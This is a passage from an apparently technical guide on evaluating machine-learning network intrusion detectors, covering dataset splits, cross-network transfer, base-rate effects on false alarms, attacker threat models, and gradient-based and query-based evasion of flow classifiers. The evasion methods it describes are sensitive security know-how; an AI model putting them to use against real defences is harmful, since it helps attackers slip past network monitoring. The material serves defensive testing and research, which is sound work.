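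The same strict test gives 0.949 on the corrected dataset, which is harder to explain. Campos credits the repaired flows and labels. The corrected version also left out failed attacks, which probably made the task easier. Port scans may explain much of the rest. Campos merged them with the infiltration attacks, and the merged class makes up 29% of all attack flows in the original dataset. In the corrected version, this class has about 72,000 more flows and one more campaign. The additional flows are probably the Thursday scan that the original labels as benign. If so, a model trained on the original data learned from that scan that scanning is harmless and was then tested on the other scan. A companion model that had to name the type of attack caught no flows of this class in the original data but caught most of them in the corrected data. Wrong labels that barely affect a random-split score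 can therefore lower the score substantially when the test attack is new.

A campaign split doesn't always lower the score. On UNSW-NB15, where every campaign contains every attack type, a random forest separated attacks from benign traffic with a balanced accuracy (the average detection rate across classes) of 99.3%. Its balanced accuracy was 38.2% when it also had to name the attack type.

Friji and colleagues tested a graph neural network, a model that processes each flow together with others that share an address. They split ToN_IoT by the attacker's address and put different attack types in the training and test data.

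| Model | F1, random split | F1, split by attacker | Detection rate, by attacker | False-positive rate, by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.996 | 0.481 | 99.6% | 14% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.989 | 0.344 | 94.8% | 12% |
| Earlier graph network | 0.990 | 0.902 | 98.1% | 9.3% |
| Graph network by Friji and colleagues | not reported | 0.937 | 99.1% | 5.7% |

The two simple models still catch nearly every attack, and their false-positive rates are not much worse than the others'. Their low F1 scores are probably due to the mix of traffic. The published precision, detection rate and false-positive rate together imply that attacks made up about 30% of the test flows for the graph networks but only 6% or 7% for the simple models. With 30% attacks, XGBoost's F1 would be about 0.86. The ordinary network's published F1 is also inconsistent with its precision and detection rate,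 which give 0.52. The experiment is good evidence that a random split hides a false-alarm problem, but only weak evidence that graph networks solve it.

### Testing on another network

In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti objected that most researchers treated each new public dataset as "yet another" testbed. They proposed using the datasets together, so that a detector trained on one network is tested on traffic from another.

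Campos did this with CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, using only the features and labels they share. This is a fairly easy version of the test because the same institute made both datasets with largely the same attack tools. AdaBoost in the table is an older boosting method. The false-positive rates were calculated from the published balanced accuracies.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Detection rate | Precision | False-positive rate |
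|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 68.3% | 89.7% | 10.9% |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 23.5% | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| 2017 | 2018 | AdaBoost | 36.7% | 87.7% | 7.1% |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 40.1% | 53.8% | 8.5% |
| 2018 | 2017 | XGBoost | 29.5% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
| 2018 | 2017 | AdaBoost | 63.3% | 32.5% | 32.1% |

No model caught 70% of the attacks in either direction. Campos also remarks that precision holds up when the models train on the 2017 data and falls markedly when they train on the 2018 data. The random forest's precision falls because attacks make up only 20% of the 2017 flows it is then tested on, compared with 58% of the 2018 flows, where Campos kept only about 2 million of the 13.5 million benign ones. Its false-positive rate is slightly lower on the 2017 data than on the 2018 data. If Campos had kept all the benign flows, the forest's precision on the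 2018 data would have been about 56%, close to its 53.8% on the 2017 data. The other two models did raise more false alarms on the 2017 data.

Averaging over several classes can hide this. An XGBoost model that classifies flows by attack type, trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data, has an F1 of 0.813 but a balanced accuracy of 0.286. The F1 is apparently high because it weights each class by its size and most flows are benign.

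Anomaly detectors can also lose performance when moved between networks, even though they learn only normal use. Campos cites a 2022 study by Verkerken and others that tested four unsupervised methods, which need no attack labels, on these two datasets. The methods did well within each dataset but lost performance when moved to the other.

A poor result on another network shows that a model can't be assumed to work on a new network as delivered. The detector may still be usable if its owner can retrain it on local traffic, but retraining needs local labels, which few organisations have.

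### When attacks are rare

Public datasets contain far more attacks than traffic on a normal working day. Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and the detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 99 of the malicious flows and 9,999 of the 999,900 benign ones, so only 0.98% of its 10,098 alerts are real. At one minute per alert, an analyst would need 168 hours to review one day's alerts.

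In general, if p is the share of flows that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

When p is tiny, f matters far more than d:

| False-positive rate | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

The argument comes from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy means judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers, which writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection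 rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that rate.

How many false alarms people will tolerate is less certain. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Those studies suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

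The calculation is often too pessimistic because it treats each flow as a separate alert. An analyst can group thousands of alerts from one scan into a single incident, and can silence alerts from a nightly backup that keeps triggering the detector. Missed flows also matter less if the detector catches another part of the same attack. But grouping would have to work extremely well to make the random forest that Campos moved from the 2017 to the 2018 data usable. Its false-positive rate would give the example network about 109,000 false alerts a day alongside 68 real ones.

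Confirming a low false-positive rate also takes a lot of benign traffic. A tester who sees no false alarms in n independent benign flows can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 independent benign flows with no false alarms, and more in practice because real flows repeat and so aren't independent.

### How AUROC can hide the problem

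False-positive rates up to 0.1% cover one-thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so they can contribute at most 0.001 to AUROC. A detector that catches no attacks at false-positive rates up to 0.1% and every attack above that would have an AUROC of 0.999. On the example network, it would raise about 1,000 false alerts before it caught any attacks.

Arp and colleagues give a real example from another part of security, finding flaws in program code. A neural network had an AUROC of 0.984, and a much simpler linear model had 0.986. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, the network found 81.8% of the flaws and the linear model found 96.3%, so the network missed about five times as many.

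They found a similar pattern with Kitsune, the detector built from autoencoders. Its developers had recorded two hours of traffic in which the Mirai botnet infected a network of three PCs and nine smart devices. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a rule that counts packets over ten seconds and raises an alert if the count is unusually high or low.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
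|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% |
| Packet count | 0.998 | 99.6% |

Arp and colleagues do not recommend the packet count for real networks, where an infection would be a tiny part of the traffic. In this recording, all normal activity appears to stop when the attack begins, which makes the attack easy to spot. The comparison shows that results on this recording cannot justify a complex detector. They recommend plotting the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate that operators could handle, and also reporting precision and detection rate.

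### Old objections and recent evidence

Many of these difficulties were already familiar in 2010, when Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson published *Outside the Closed World*, an influential paper on why operators rarely used the anomaly detectors researchers kept producing. They argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its training data than at finding meaningful novelties. They also gave five reasons why intrusion detection is harder than tasks such as recommending products: errors have serious consequences, training data is scarce, normal traffic varies enormously, detectors are hard to evaluate soundly, and there is a "semantic gap" between a report of unusual traffic and an explanation an operator can act on.

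Arp and colleagues later drew up a list of ten pitfalls for machine learning across computer security:

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data does not represent the traffic in real use |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or change over time |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns an artefact, such as the attackers' address range |
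| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings or thresholds on the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | Researchers skip the comparison with simple or established methods |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The score hides something that matters in use, such as false alarms |
| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers forget how rare attacks are when they interpret the score |
| Lab-only evaluation | Researchers test only in a laboratory and do not discuss the limits |
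| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the model itself |

Arp and colleagues had two reviewers check each of 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls found in them. Only four of the 30 were about network intrusion detection, so the percentages describe security research in general. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors. Of 135 authors, 49 replied, and on average they agreed with 63% of the findings.

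Goldschmidt and Chudá wrote in 2025 that most of the problems Sommer and Paxson described persist, because they are inherent to networks and security. The scarcity of data has eased the most. Goldschmidt and Chudá doubt that scarcity is still the main issue, because so many public datasets are available, and they think researchers often don't know which datasets exist or how to use them. Realistic traffic with reliable labels is still hard to get.

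Campos's 2026 experiments support two of the other objections. The transfer results show that variation between networks can badly affect a detector. The semantic gap appears in the poor scores for naming attacks. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the best attack-naming models caught only about a quarter of the attack flows. Training a separate detector for each attack type helped. For distributed denial-of-service floods, which come from many machines at once, it raised the detection rate from 0.2% to 68.4%, although half of the alerts were false.

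Weak evaluation also continues. Campos collected near-perfect scores, some from as late as 2025, and many of the studies reporting such scores use simple random splits. Campos did not sample the literature systematically, so these examples show that the practice continues but not how common it is. Dietz et al., in *The Missing Link in Network Intrusion Detection*, still describe the systems operators use as largely signature-based.

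### What an operator needs to know

A detector can do well on every test described so far and still be impractical, for instance because it is too slow for the traffic on the available hardware. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider (2023) proposed a "pragmatic assessment" that accounts for such factors. They concluded that published research gives almost no basis for estimating how useful machine learning is to an operator. They then re-tested existing methods for classifying malicious traffic, using hundreds of configurations, four hardware platforms and several scenarios with an active attacker. They also checked their claims in a study with security practitioners.

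They started from practitioners' scepticism, which they wanted to reduce by changing how researchers test. To interpret a detector's score, readers need to know the hardware, the processing speed, the amount of labelled data and the resources needed for retraining, because a change in any of these may change which of two detectors scores higher.

### Public benchmarks as a common yardstick

Despite this, there is a good case for continuing to use public datasets. Few outsiders can check a result on private traffic, and two detectors tested on different traffic are hard to compare. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that a fair comparison needs a dataset that stays the same. Constant updates would keep the dataset current, but new scores could not be compared with those from the year before.

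Results on a shared dataset are comparable only if everyone uses the same split between training and test data. Many datasets come without one, so researchers make their own. NSL-KDD, though old, comes with separate training and test sets that contain different attacks. On it, the best single-comparison models built by D'hooge and colleagues reached an AUROC of only 0.819. On password guessing in the combined collection, where they made their own split, the best reached 0.964.

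Public benchmarks also can't reliably distinguish between detectors that score near the top of the scale. D'hooge and colleagues argue that nobody can rank new models by differences of a fraction of a percentage point when very simple models score almost as well. A public benchmark can still show whether a detector fails on easy attacks or whether a change has made it worse. To show that one detector is better than another, researchers need a published train-test split that keeps each attack campaign together, a simple model for comparison, and a test on a second network.

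## Deciding what the attacker can know and change

The tests so far used attacks that nobody had altered to avoid detection. Before testing against someone who does alter them, the tester has to decide what that person knows and can do. For example, a result showing that 80% of altered attacks escape a detector should worry operators if the attacker only had to slow down some traffic, but it would mean much less for a working network if the attacker needed a copy of the model and edited the model's inputs directly.

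### Writing the assumptions down

Security researchers call a written statement of such assumptions a threat model. For evasion, it should cover the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and means. For the password guesser described earlier, it might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Send at least 100 guesses a day to the login server for a week without an alert |
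| Knowledge | The detector reads flow records and probably uses duration, packet counts and byte counts. The attacker doesn't know the model or the threshold |
| Access | One machine outside the network, which sees the server's replies but no alerts |
| Means | Change the timing, size and number of the attacker's own packets |

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers' goals into three groups: disrupting a system, making it give wrong results and extracting private information. Evasion belongs to the second group, but a tester needs a more specific goal, because getting one flow past a detector is much easier than keeping up an attack for a week. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that the threat model should also describe the whole defensive system, since real attackers want more than to fool one model. For example,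 an attacker guessing passwords still fails if they get past the learned detector but set off a signature.

### Full, partial and no knowledge

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the model's design and its settings, and can use it to compute gradients, which show how the model's score responds to a small change in each input value. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to query it by submitting inputs and seeing the answers. A grey-box attacker knows more than a black-box attacker but less than a white-box one.

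To have full knowledge of a detector in a real network, an attacker needs the model file, the list of features, the exporter that computes them, the way the detector rescales them, and the alert threshold. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, consider this highly improbable for a private detector. They add that even a publicly sold product is hard to know accurately, because customers set it up differently.

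An attacker with partial knowledge of a detector can train a surrogate model to stand in for it. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs the evasion on the surrogate and then tries it on the real detector. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) assumes such an attacker, who knows the detector's model type and input features and can collect benign traffic from internet-connected devices.

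NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces that are readily available for normal use. This reasoning fits an online image classifier, which returns a result to anyone who uploads a picture. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) observes that black-box attacks replace knowledge with interaction. An intrusion detector normally reports only to its operators, so an outsider lacks that interaction.

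The same label can also cover attackers with very different knowledge and resources. In *PLAA* (2026), the black-box attacker knows neither the features nor the model. In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026), the attacker is also an outsider, but can build a simulated network resembling the target's and train a substitute model. elShehaby and Matrawy criticise other "black-box" papers for giving the attacker the target's feature set or exporter. It is safer to check what each paper gives the attacker than to rely on the label.

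Preprocessing is the easiest item on that list to miss. As the repairs to CIC-IDS2017 showed, the same packets produce different flow records depending on when the exporter ends a flow. An attacker who correctly guesses that the detector uses flow duration may still misjudge the value it will compute.

### A model of realistic attackers

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) describes the attacker more precisely than the three labels do, by how much "power" the attacker has over five elements of the system. The attacker in the paper already controls at least one machine inside the monitored network and wants to take over more without being detected, and so starts with better access than the password guesser.

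| Element | What power over it allows | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reading it to train a copy, or writing to it to poison the model | Unlikely. The attacker must break into a well-protected machine or into the vendor |
| Feature set | Choosing which properties of the traffic to change | Partial knowledge is realistic, full knowledge is hard to get, and complete ignorance is unlikely |
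| Trained model | Finding where the boundary between benign and malicious lies | Unlikely |
| Feedback | Trying variations and keeping those that work | A few uncertain answers at best, unless the attacker can get the same product |
| Depth of manipulation | Changing traffic, or changing the feature vector itself | Changing traffic is realistic. Changing the vector requires control of the detector's own components |

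An attacker can realistically know some of a detector's features, because detectors all analyse the same kinds of traffic data and an expert can guess many of the features they use. The most realistic attacker in this model changes real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues think that someone of average skill could mount such an attack at low cost.

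They focus most on feedback, which an attacker can get only by overcoming two obstacles. Each query sends suspicious traffic into the network, where other defences may notice it, so a careful attacker has to spread a small number of queries over days or weeks. The attacker must then find out what the detector decided. Waiting for the operators to react is unreliable, because they may take a long time to review an alert or never act on it.

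Apruzzese and colleagues identify three ways around the second obstacle. If the detector automatically blocks what it flags, the attacker can see which connections fail, but has to know that the detector caused the failure. An attacker could also break into the detector's logs or console, though someone with that much access has little need for subtle evasion. The third way is to buy the same commercial product and test it privately. That removes any limit on queries, but costs money and requires knowing which product the target uses and how it is set up.

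Few published attacks fit this description. Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed work up to March 2021 and found that five of 38 attack scenarios changed traffic, while the rest changed feature vectors. They rate one of the five as very realistic. Its attacker knew only some of the features and got no feedback from the detector, but still reduced the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%. They consider another attack less feasible, despite its higher success rate, because the attacker saw the detector's outputs. It evaded a botnet detector almost 80% of the time after a few dozen queries.

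### What the attacker can change

An attacker's changes can enter at three points. A feature-space change edits the feature vector directly. A traffic-level change alters packets, and the exporter then recomputes the features from them. A host-level change alters what the attacker does on a machine they control, for example by running a password-guessing program more slowly, which produces new traffic. An attacker can normally make only the last two kinds of change.

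They don't give equal control over every feature. In the password-guessing example, control is divided roughly as follows:

| Feature | Who determines it |
|---|---|
| Packets and bytes from the client, mean client packet size | Mostly the attacker, within the rules of the login protocol |
| Packets and bytes from the server | The server, in response to what the attacker sends |
| Duration, packets per second | Both: the attacker can pause, but the server may close an idle connection |

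The features also constrain each other. Mean packet size equals bytes divided by packets, so nobody can set all three freely.

In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2024) score how easily an attacker can change a feature without breaking the attack, from 0 for extremely hard to 1. The score is the geometric mean of five components, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Addresses, ports and protocol identifiers get a zero because changing them usually stops the attack from reaching its target. Another component falls as the number of correlated features, c, rises. It equals 0.5 + 0.5/2^c, which is 0.75 for one correlated feature and about 0.56 for three.

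The score is a useful starting point, but who controls a feature depends on the attack. elShehaby and Matrawy treat features of the server's replies as very hard for an attacker to change, which fits password guessing. However, an attacker flooding a web server can request a different page and get a reply of a different size. That change alone would disturb a model that had learned the 11,595-byte replies in CIC-IDS2017. When an infected computer contacts its control server, the attacker runs both ends and can also choose the port and the replies. The security company Palo Alto Networks reports that users of the attack tool Cobalt Strike can evade conventional detection of this traffic by editing a text file. The report covers signature-based detection and doesn't show that learned detectors fail in the same way.

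A change can also be possible and yet useless. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK: Realistic Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Intelligent Network Intrusion Detection*, give the example of an attack that ties up a web server by holding connections open. The gaps between its packets last 20 to 30 seconds, and the server closes any connection that is silent for more than 30. They consider three changes to the shortest and longest gap:

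| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 s | 28 s | The attack still works |
| 18 s | 32 s | The server closes the connection, so the attack fails |
| 26 s | 24 s | Impossible, since the shortest gap exceeds the longest |

All three might fool a model, and a test that edits feature vectors without checking them would count all three as successes.

### The case that evasion is impractical

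elShehaby and Matrawy make the fullest case that the evasion attacks in most research papers would not work in practice. They reviewed papers published since 2022 and drew an attack tree, a diagram that starts from the attacker's goal and branches into everything needed to reach it. At some branches any one option is enough, while at others the attacker needs all of them.

The tree begins with a choice between changing features and changing packets. To change features, the attacker needs to know which ones can change, have up-to-date knowledge of the model, and have access to the feature vector, which an outsider almost never has. Changing packets doesn't require that access, but the altered packets must remain valid, still do the attack's damage, and produce the intended feature values. They usually alter other features too, which may push the score the wrong way. The attacker also still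 needs to know about the features and the model.

They sort the obstacles under three main headings: what the attacker knows, where the change happens, and whether the detector may change. Under the second, they note that image attacks can adjust thousands of similar pixels independently, whereas flow features mix flags, categories and counts with fixed relationships. They also cite an earlier survey's finding that researchers rarely check whether their altered attacks still work.

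An attacker needs time to design an evasion, and the operator may retrain the detector in the meantime. To follow up this third heading, elShehaby and Matrawy built three detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018: an ordinary neural network, a convolutional network (which looks for patterns across neighbouring inputs), and a linear support vector machine (which separates the classes with a flat boundary). They retrained each one daily on a random sample of the new data and data from earlier days, without adding any altered attacks.

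The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the model on day n and used the model's gradients to edit feature vectors. elShehaby and Matrawy tested the edits on that day's model and on the models from the next two days. They computed the edits with three standard methods, and the table gives the results for one of them, PGD. The false-positive rates were calculated from the published scores, which imply that half the test flows were attacks.

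| Detector | Measure | No attack | Day n | Day n+1 | Day n+2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Detection rate | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| | False-positive rate | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Convolutional network | Detection rate | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| | False-positive rate | 0.6% | 75% | 11% | 4% |
| Support vector machine | Detection rate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
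| | False-positive rate | 0.4% | 70% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Edits that were one day out of date did far less damage, but the ordinary network still missed more than 10% of the attacks, up from none. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 58.4% on day n, mainly because of false alarms, since elShehaby and Matrawy had altered the benign test flows as well as the attacks. An attacker trying to evade detection has no reason to alter benign flows, so the results for the other two detectors are better evidence about evasion.

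The experiment probably overstates how well retraining protects against evasion. Different days in this dataset contain different attacks, so each retraining may have changed the model much more than it would on a network where one day resembles the next. The attacker also did not look for changes that would survive retraining. elShehaby and Matrawy note that an update can leave some evasions working or even make new ones possible. Retraining on live traffic may also let attackers influence the training data.

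They don't claim that evasion is impossible. They consider three routes possibly feasible:

- **Blind variation:** the attacker makes random changes without any feedback. These can backfire and make the traffic easier to detect.
- **Indirect feedback:** the attacker infers the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times. These also vary with network load and hardware, and collecting them takes long access to the network.
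- **A surrogate trained on similar data:** the attacker needs traffic close to the target's training data. The study they examined gave the attacker half of the target's training dataset, which they call impractical.

### The case for testing it anyway

Much of this argument concerns attackers who aim for particular feature values. An attacker who varies an attack until it works can skip most of the packet branch, including the step of converting chosen feature values back into packets. elShehaby and Matrawy similarly ask why an attacker with access to a detector's outputs would use gradients when trial and error would work. They regard such blind variation as the most practical attack and expect retraining to have little effect on it. Their evidence therefore casts much more doubt on the practicality of sophisticated evasion than on that of evasion in general.

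Incidents also suggest that attackers use simple methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no case involving gradients. It then examined webpages from a set of about 9,000 that a security company's phishing detector had been uncertain about in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the training data, but a small subset of the rest contained tricks that have been known for decades. PromptRiskDB, which republishes a record of the case, lists 25 uses of an altered company-name style, 23 blurred logos and 20 cropped ones. These got past the model that compares logos, but other parts of the system caught the pages.

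This evidence does not settle whether real attackers compute gradients. The team's own answer is "We cannot prove it (yet)." A victim can rarely tell how an attacker arrived at a change, so incident reports could easily miss the use of gradients. The phishing sample also contained only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would have left out very effective evasions, which make the detector confidently wrong.

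Simple evasion can work on a large scale. *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting*, recorded by the OECD in July 2026, describes the security company Barracuda's finding that attackers had hidden harmless text in more than a million phishing emails to get past filters, including AI-based ones. But an email attacker can get feedback by sending test messages to their own account. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviewed documented evasions of several kinds of system and concluded that they typically begin when someone finds a way to query the model without limit. In one case, researchers found that the email-security company Proofpoint was including its model's outputs in message headers. Network detectors rarely reveal so much, so these cases are only indirect evidence about them.

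Commercial products can give an attacker the missing feedback. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues describe how researchers studied the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which runs on the user's own computer and accepts unlimited queries. The researchers worked out which features mattered most and disguised a malicious page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records a similar exercise on network traffic, in which Palo Alto Networks researchers evaded a stand-in for their company's detector of malware control traffic by repeatedly querying it and adjusting the samples.

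Vitorino and colleagues also argue that query attacks are becoming more feasible because detectors process more and more traffic. More traffic may help an attacker hide queries, but it doesn't let the attacker see the detector's outputs.

When deciding what an attacker can know and change, the effort and money an attack takes are probably a better guide than whether it is possible. The 2023 paper examines a 2021 contest in which participants had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Yet the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the number of queries is a poor measure of how long the work took. The paper also reviews 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave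 a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

An unlikely attack can still be worth testing when a breach would do serious damage, for example in a power company's network. A well-funded attacker might buy the product, build a copy of the target's network and spend months on the attack. A vendor also has reason to test, because anyone who steals its training data could attack every customer that uses the product. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) use full-knowledge attacks to test a defence. They call the assumption of full knowledge highly unrealistic, but reason that a defence that works under it should be even more valuable in realistic conditions.

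### What each test can support

Testing only against an attacker with full knowledge of the model can miss the worst case. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) justifies this choice on the grounds that a model that withstands white-box attacks will necessarily withstand weaker black-box ones. In principle, extra knowledge cannot hurt an attacker, who can ignore it, but a test runs particular methods, which may not find the best attack. In *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (2026), a program learned by trial and error to disguise port scans. XGBoost was most vulnerable to the attacker with no knowledge of its features and least vulnerable to the one with partial knowledge. A convolutional network was most vulnerable to the attacker with full knowledge.

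Another problem is that the tests in *Categorical Robustness Assessment* allow only small changes to the rescaled features. elShehaby and Matrawy pointed out in 2024 that an altered image has to look the same to a person, but an altered flow only has to carry out the attack, so the changes can be large. A detector that passes a test with small changes may therefore still miss an attack that uses larger ones.

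| Assumption in the test | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge, edited feature vectors | The model has a weak spot, which real traffic may or may not be able to reach | The model resisted these methods within these limits |
| Full knowledge, altered traffic | Someone who obtained the model could evade it | Strong evidence for this attack and these methods, but not a guarantee |
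| Partial knowledge, surrogate model | Keeping the model secret isn't enough protection | This surrogate was a poor guide, and a better one might work |
| Feedback from the detector | Evasion is feasible for someone who can get that many answers unnoticed | The search found nothing within its allowance of queries |
| No knowledge or feedback, altered traffic | An ordinary attacker could do the same | The detector copes with these variations, but perhaps not with better-informed ones |

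Most operators should start with the last of these tests, because it assumes the least about the attacker and a successful attack in it calls for the most urgent response. The full-knowledge tests matter more when the detector is sold publicly or the network is valuable enough to attract a patient, well-funded attacker.

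## Testing evasion by changing feature values

Most published evasion tests change feature values without changing any packets. The tester takes the feature vector of an attack that the detector flags, changes some of the values slightly, and checks whether the score drops below the alert threshold. A real attacker can seldom edit the vector directly, but the test needs no network and can cover thousands of flows in an hour. It measures how easily small changes in feature values alter the model's classification. Its relevance to real attacks depends on which values the tester allows to change, how far they can move, and whether the result still describes a possible flow.

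### The problem a test has to solve

Let x be the feature vector of an attack flow and f(x) the detector's score. The tester searches for an altered vector x′ that solves

minimise f(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε and x′ ∈ F.

Here d measures the size of the change, ε is the budget (the largest change allowed), and F is the set of vectors that the tester accepts as feasible. The evasion succeeds if f(x′) falls below the alert threshold. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, look for the smallest change that alters the verdict, so the result for each flow is a distance instead of a pass or fail.

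There are several ways to measure the size of a change. Suppose an attack moves two features, one by 0.1 and the other by 0.3:

| Distance | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of features changed | 2 |
| L1 | Sum of the changes | 0.4 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance | 0.32 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.3 |

Most of the tests discussed here use L∞, which lets every changeable feature move by up to ε at the same time. Features have different units, such as bytes and seconds, so testers rescale them first, often by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. An ε of 0.1 then lets each changeable feature move by up to a tenth of its standard deviation.

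### Ways of searching

A tester with full access to a neural network can compute the gradient of its loss L and use it to change the features in ways that raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L), which moves every feature by the full budget ε in the direction that raises L. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and moves any feature that exceeds the budget back to the limit.

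PGD is normally a stronger attack than FGSM, but a poor setting can reverse this. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) found that PGD did less damage than FGSM to a network trained on UNSW-NB15. They attribute this to the way PGD pulls features back to the limit. A simpler explanation is that PGD's ten steps of 0.01 could move a feature by at most 0.1, while FGSM could move it by up to 0.3. PGD did more damage than FGSM when they raised the step size to 0.05, which is enough for PGD to move a feature by the full 0.3.

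Without the target's gradient, a tester can run a transfer attack from a surrogate model or query the target directly. In a query search, the tester changes some features, checks the target's new score and keeps the changes that lower it. SimBA changes one feature at a time, while Square Attack changes random groups of features. HopSkipJump needs only the target's verdict, not its score.

All of these methods can miss evasions. Given enough time, an exact search will find an evasion if one exists, but it requires full access to the model, which must be simple enough for a solver to handle.

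### Why tree ensembles need their own tests

Suppose a decision tree checks whether the mean client packet is smaller than 200 bytes. Raising the mean from 165 to 190 bytes doesn't change the result, but raising it to 201 sends the flow down another branch. The tree's score therefore changes only in jumps, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. This gives a gradient-based search no direction to follow, so the tree may look much harder to fool than it is.

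Rajhans and Khawarey measured this with ZOO, a query method that estimates the gradient by changing each feature slightly and observing the change in the score. They compared it with searches that don't depend on such an estimate. The table shows accuracy averaged over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. NF-ToN-IoT is a version of ToN_IoT with ten flow features, and HIKARI-2021 contains encrypted web traffic.

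| Dataset | Model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

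ZOO almost never fooled XGBoost on HIKARI-2021, but under Square Attack XGBoost did worse than random guessing on this sample, in which half the flows were benign. The attacks were allowed different numbers of queries, so the exact gaps between their results mean little. However, on a separate set of phishing addresses, ZOO did no better against XGBoost with ten times as many steps. The attacks could also change each feature independently of the others, so the low scores don't show that real traffic could evade the detector in the same way.

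An exact search works on trees because a tree's output depends only on which side of each split a value falls. Kantchelian and colleagues give a solver a yes-or-no variable for each split and a variable for each leaf (the end of a path). Constraints keep the answers consistent (a value below 100 is also below 200) and make each tree end in one leaf. A further constraint requires the sum of the leaf values to cross the threshold, and the solver minimises the distance from the original flow. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, but the solver worked on the ordinary models they tried. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the solver determines that no solution exists, no evasion is possible within the permitted changes.

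Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten 2s and 6s. The boosted trees and random forest misclassified only 0.25% and 0.20% of ordinary pictures, but they were the easiest models to evade by all four distance measures. Unlike flow features, pixels can be changed independently of each other.

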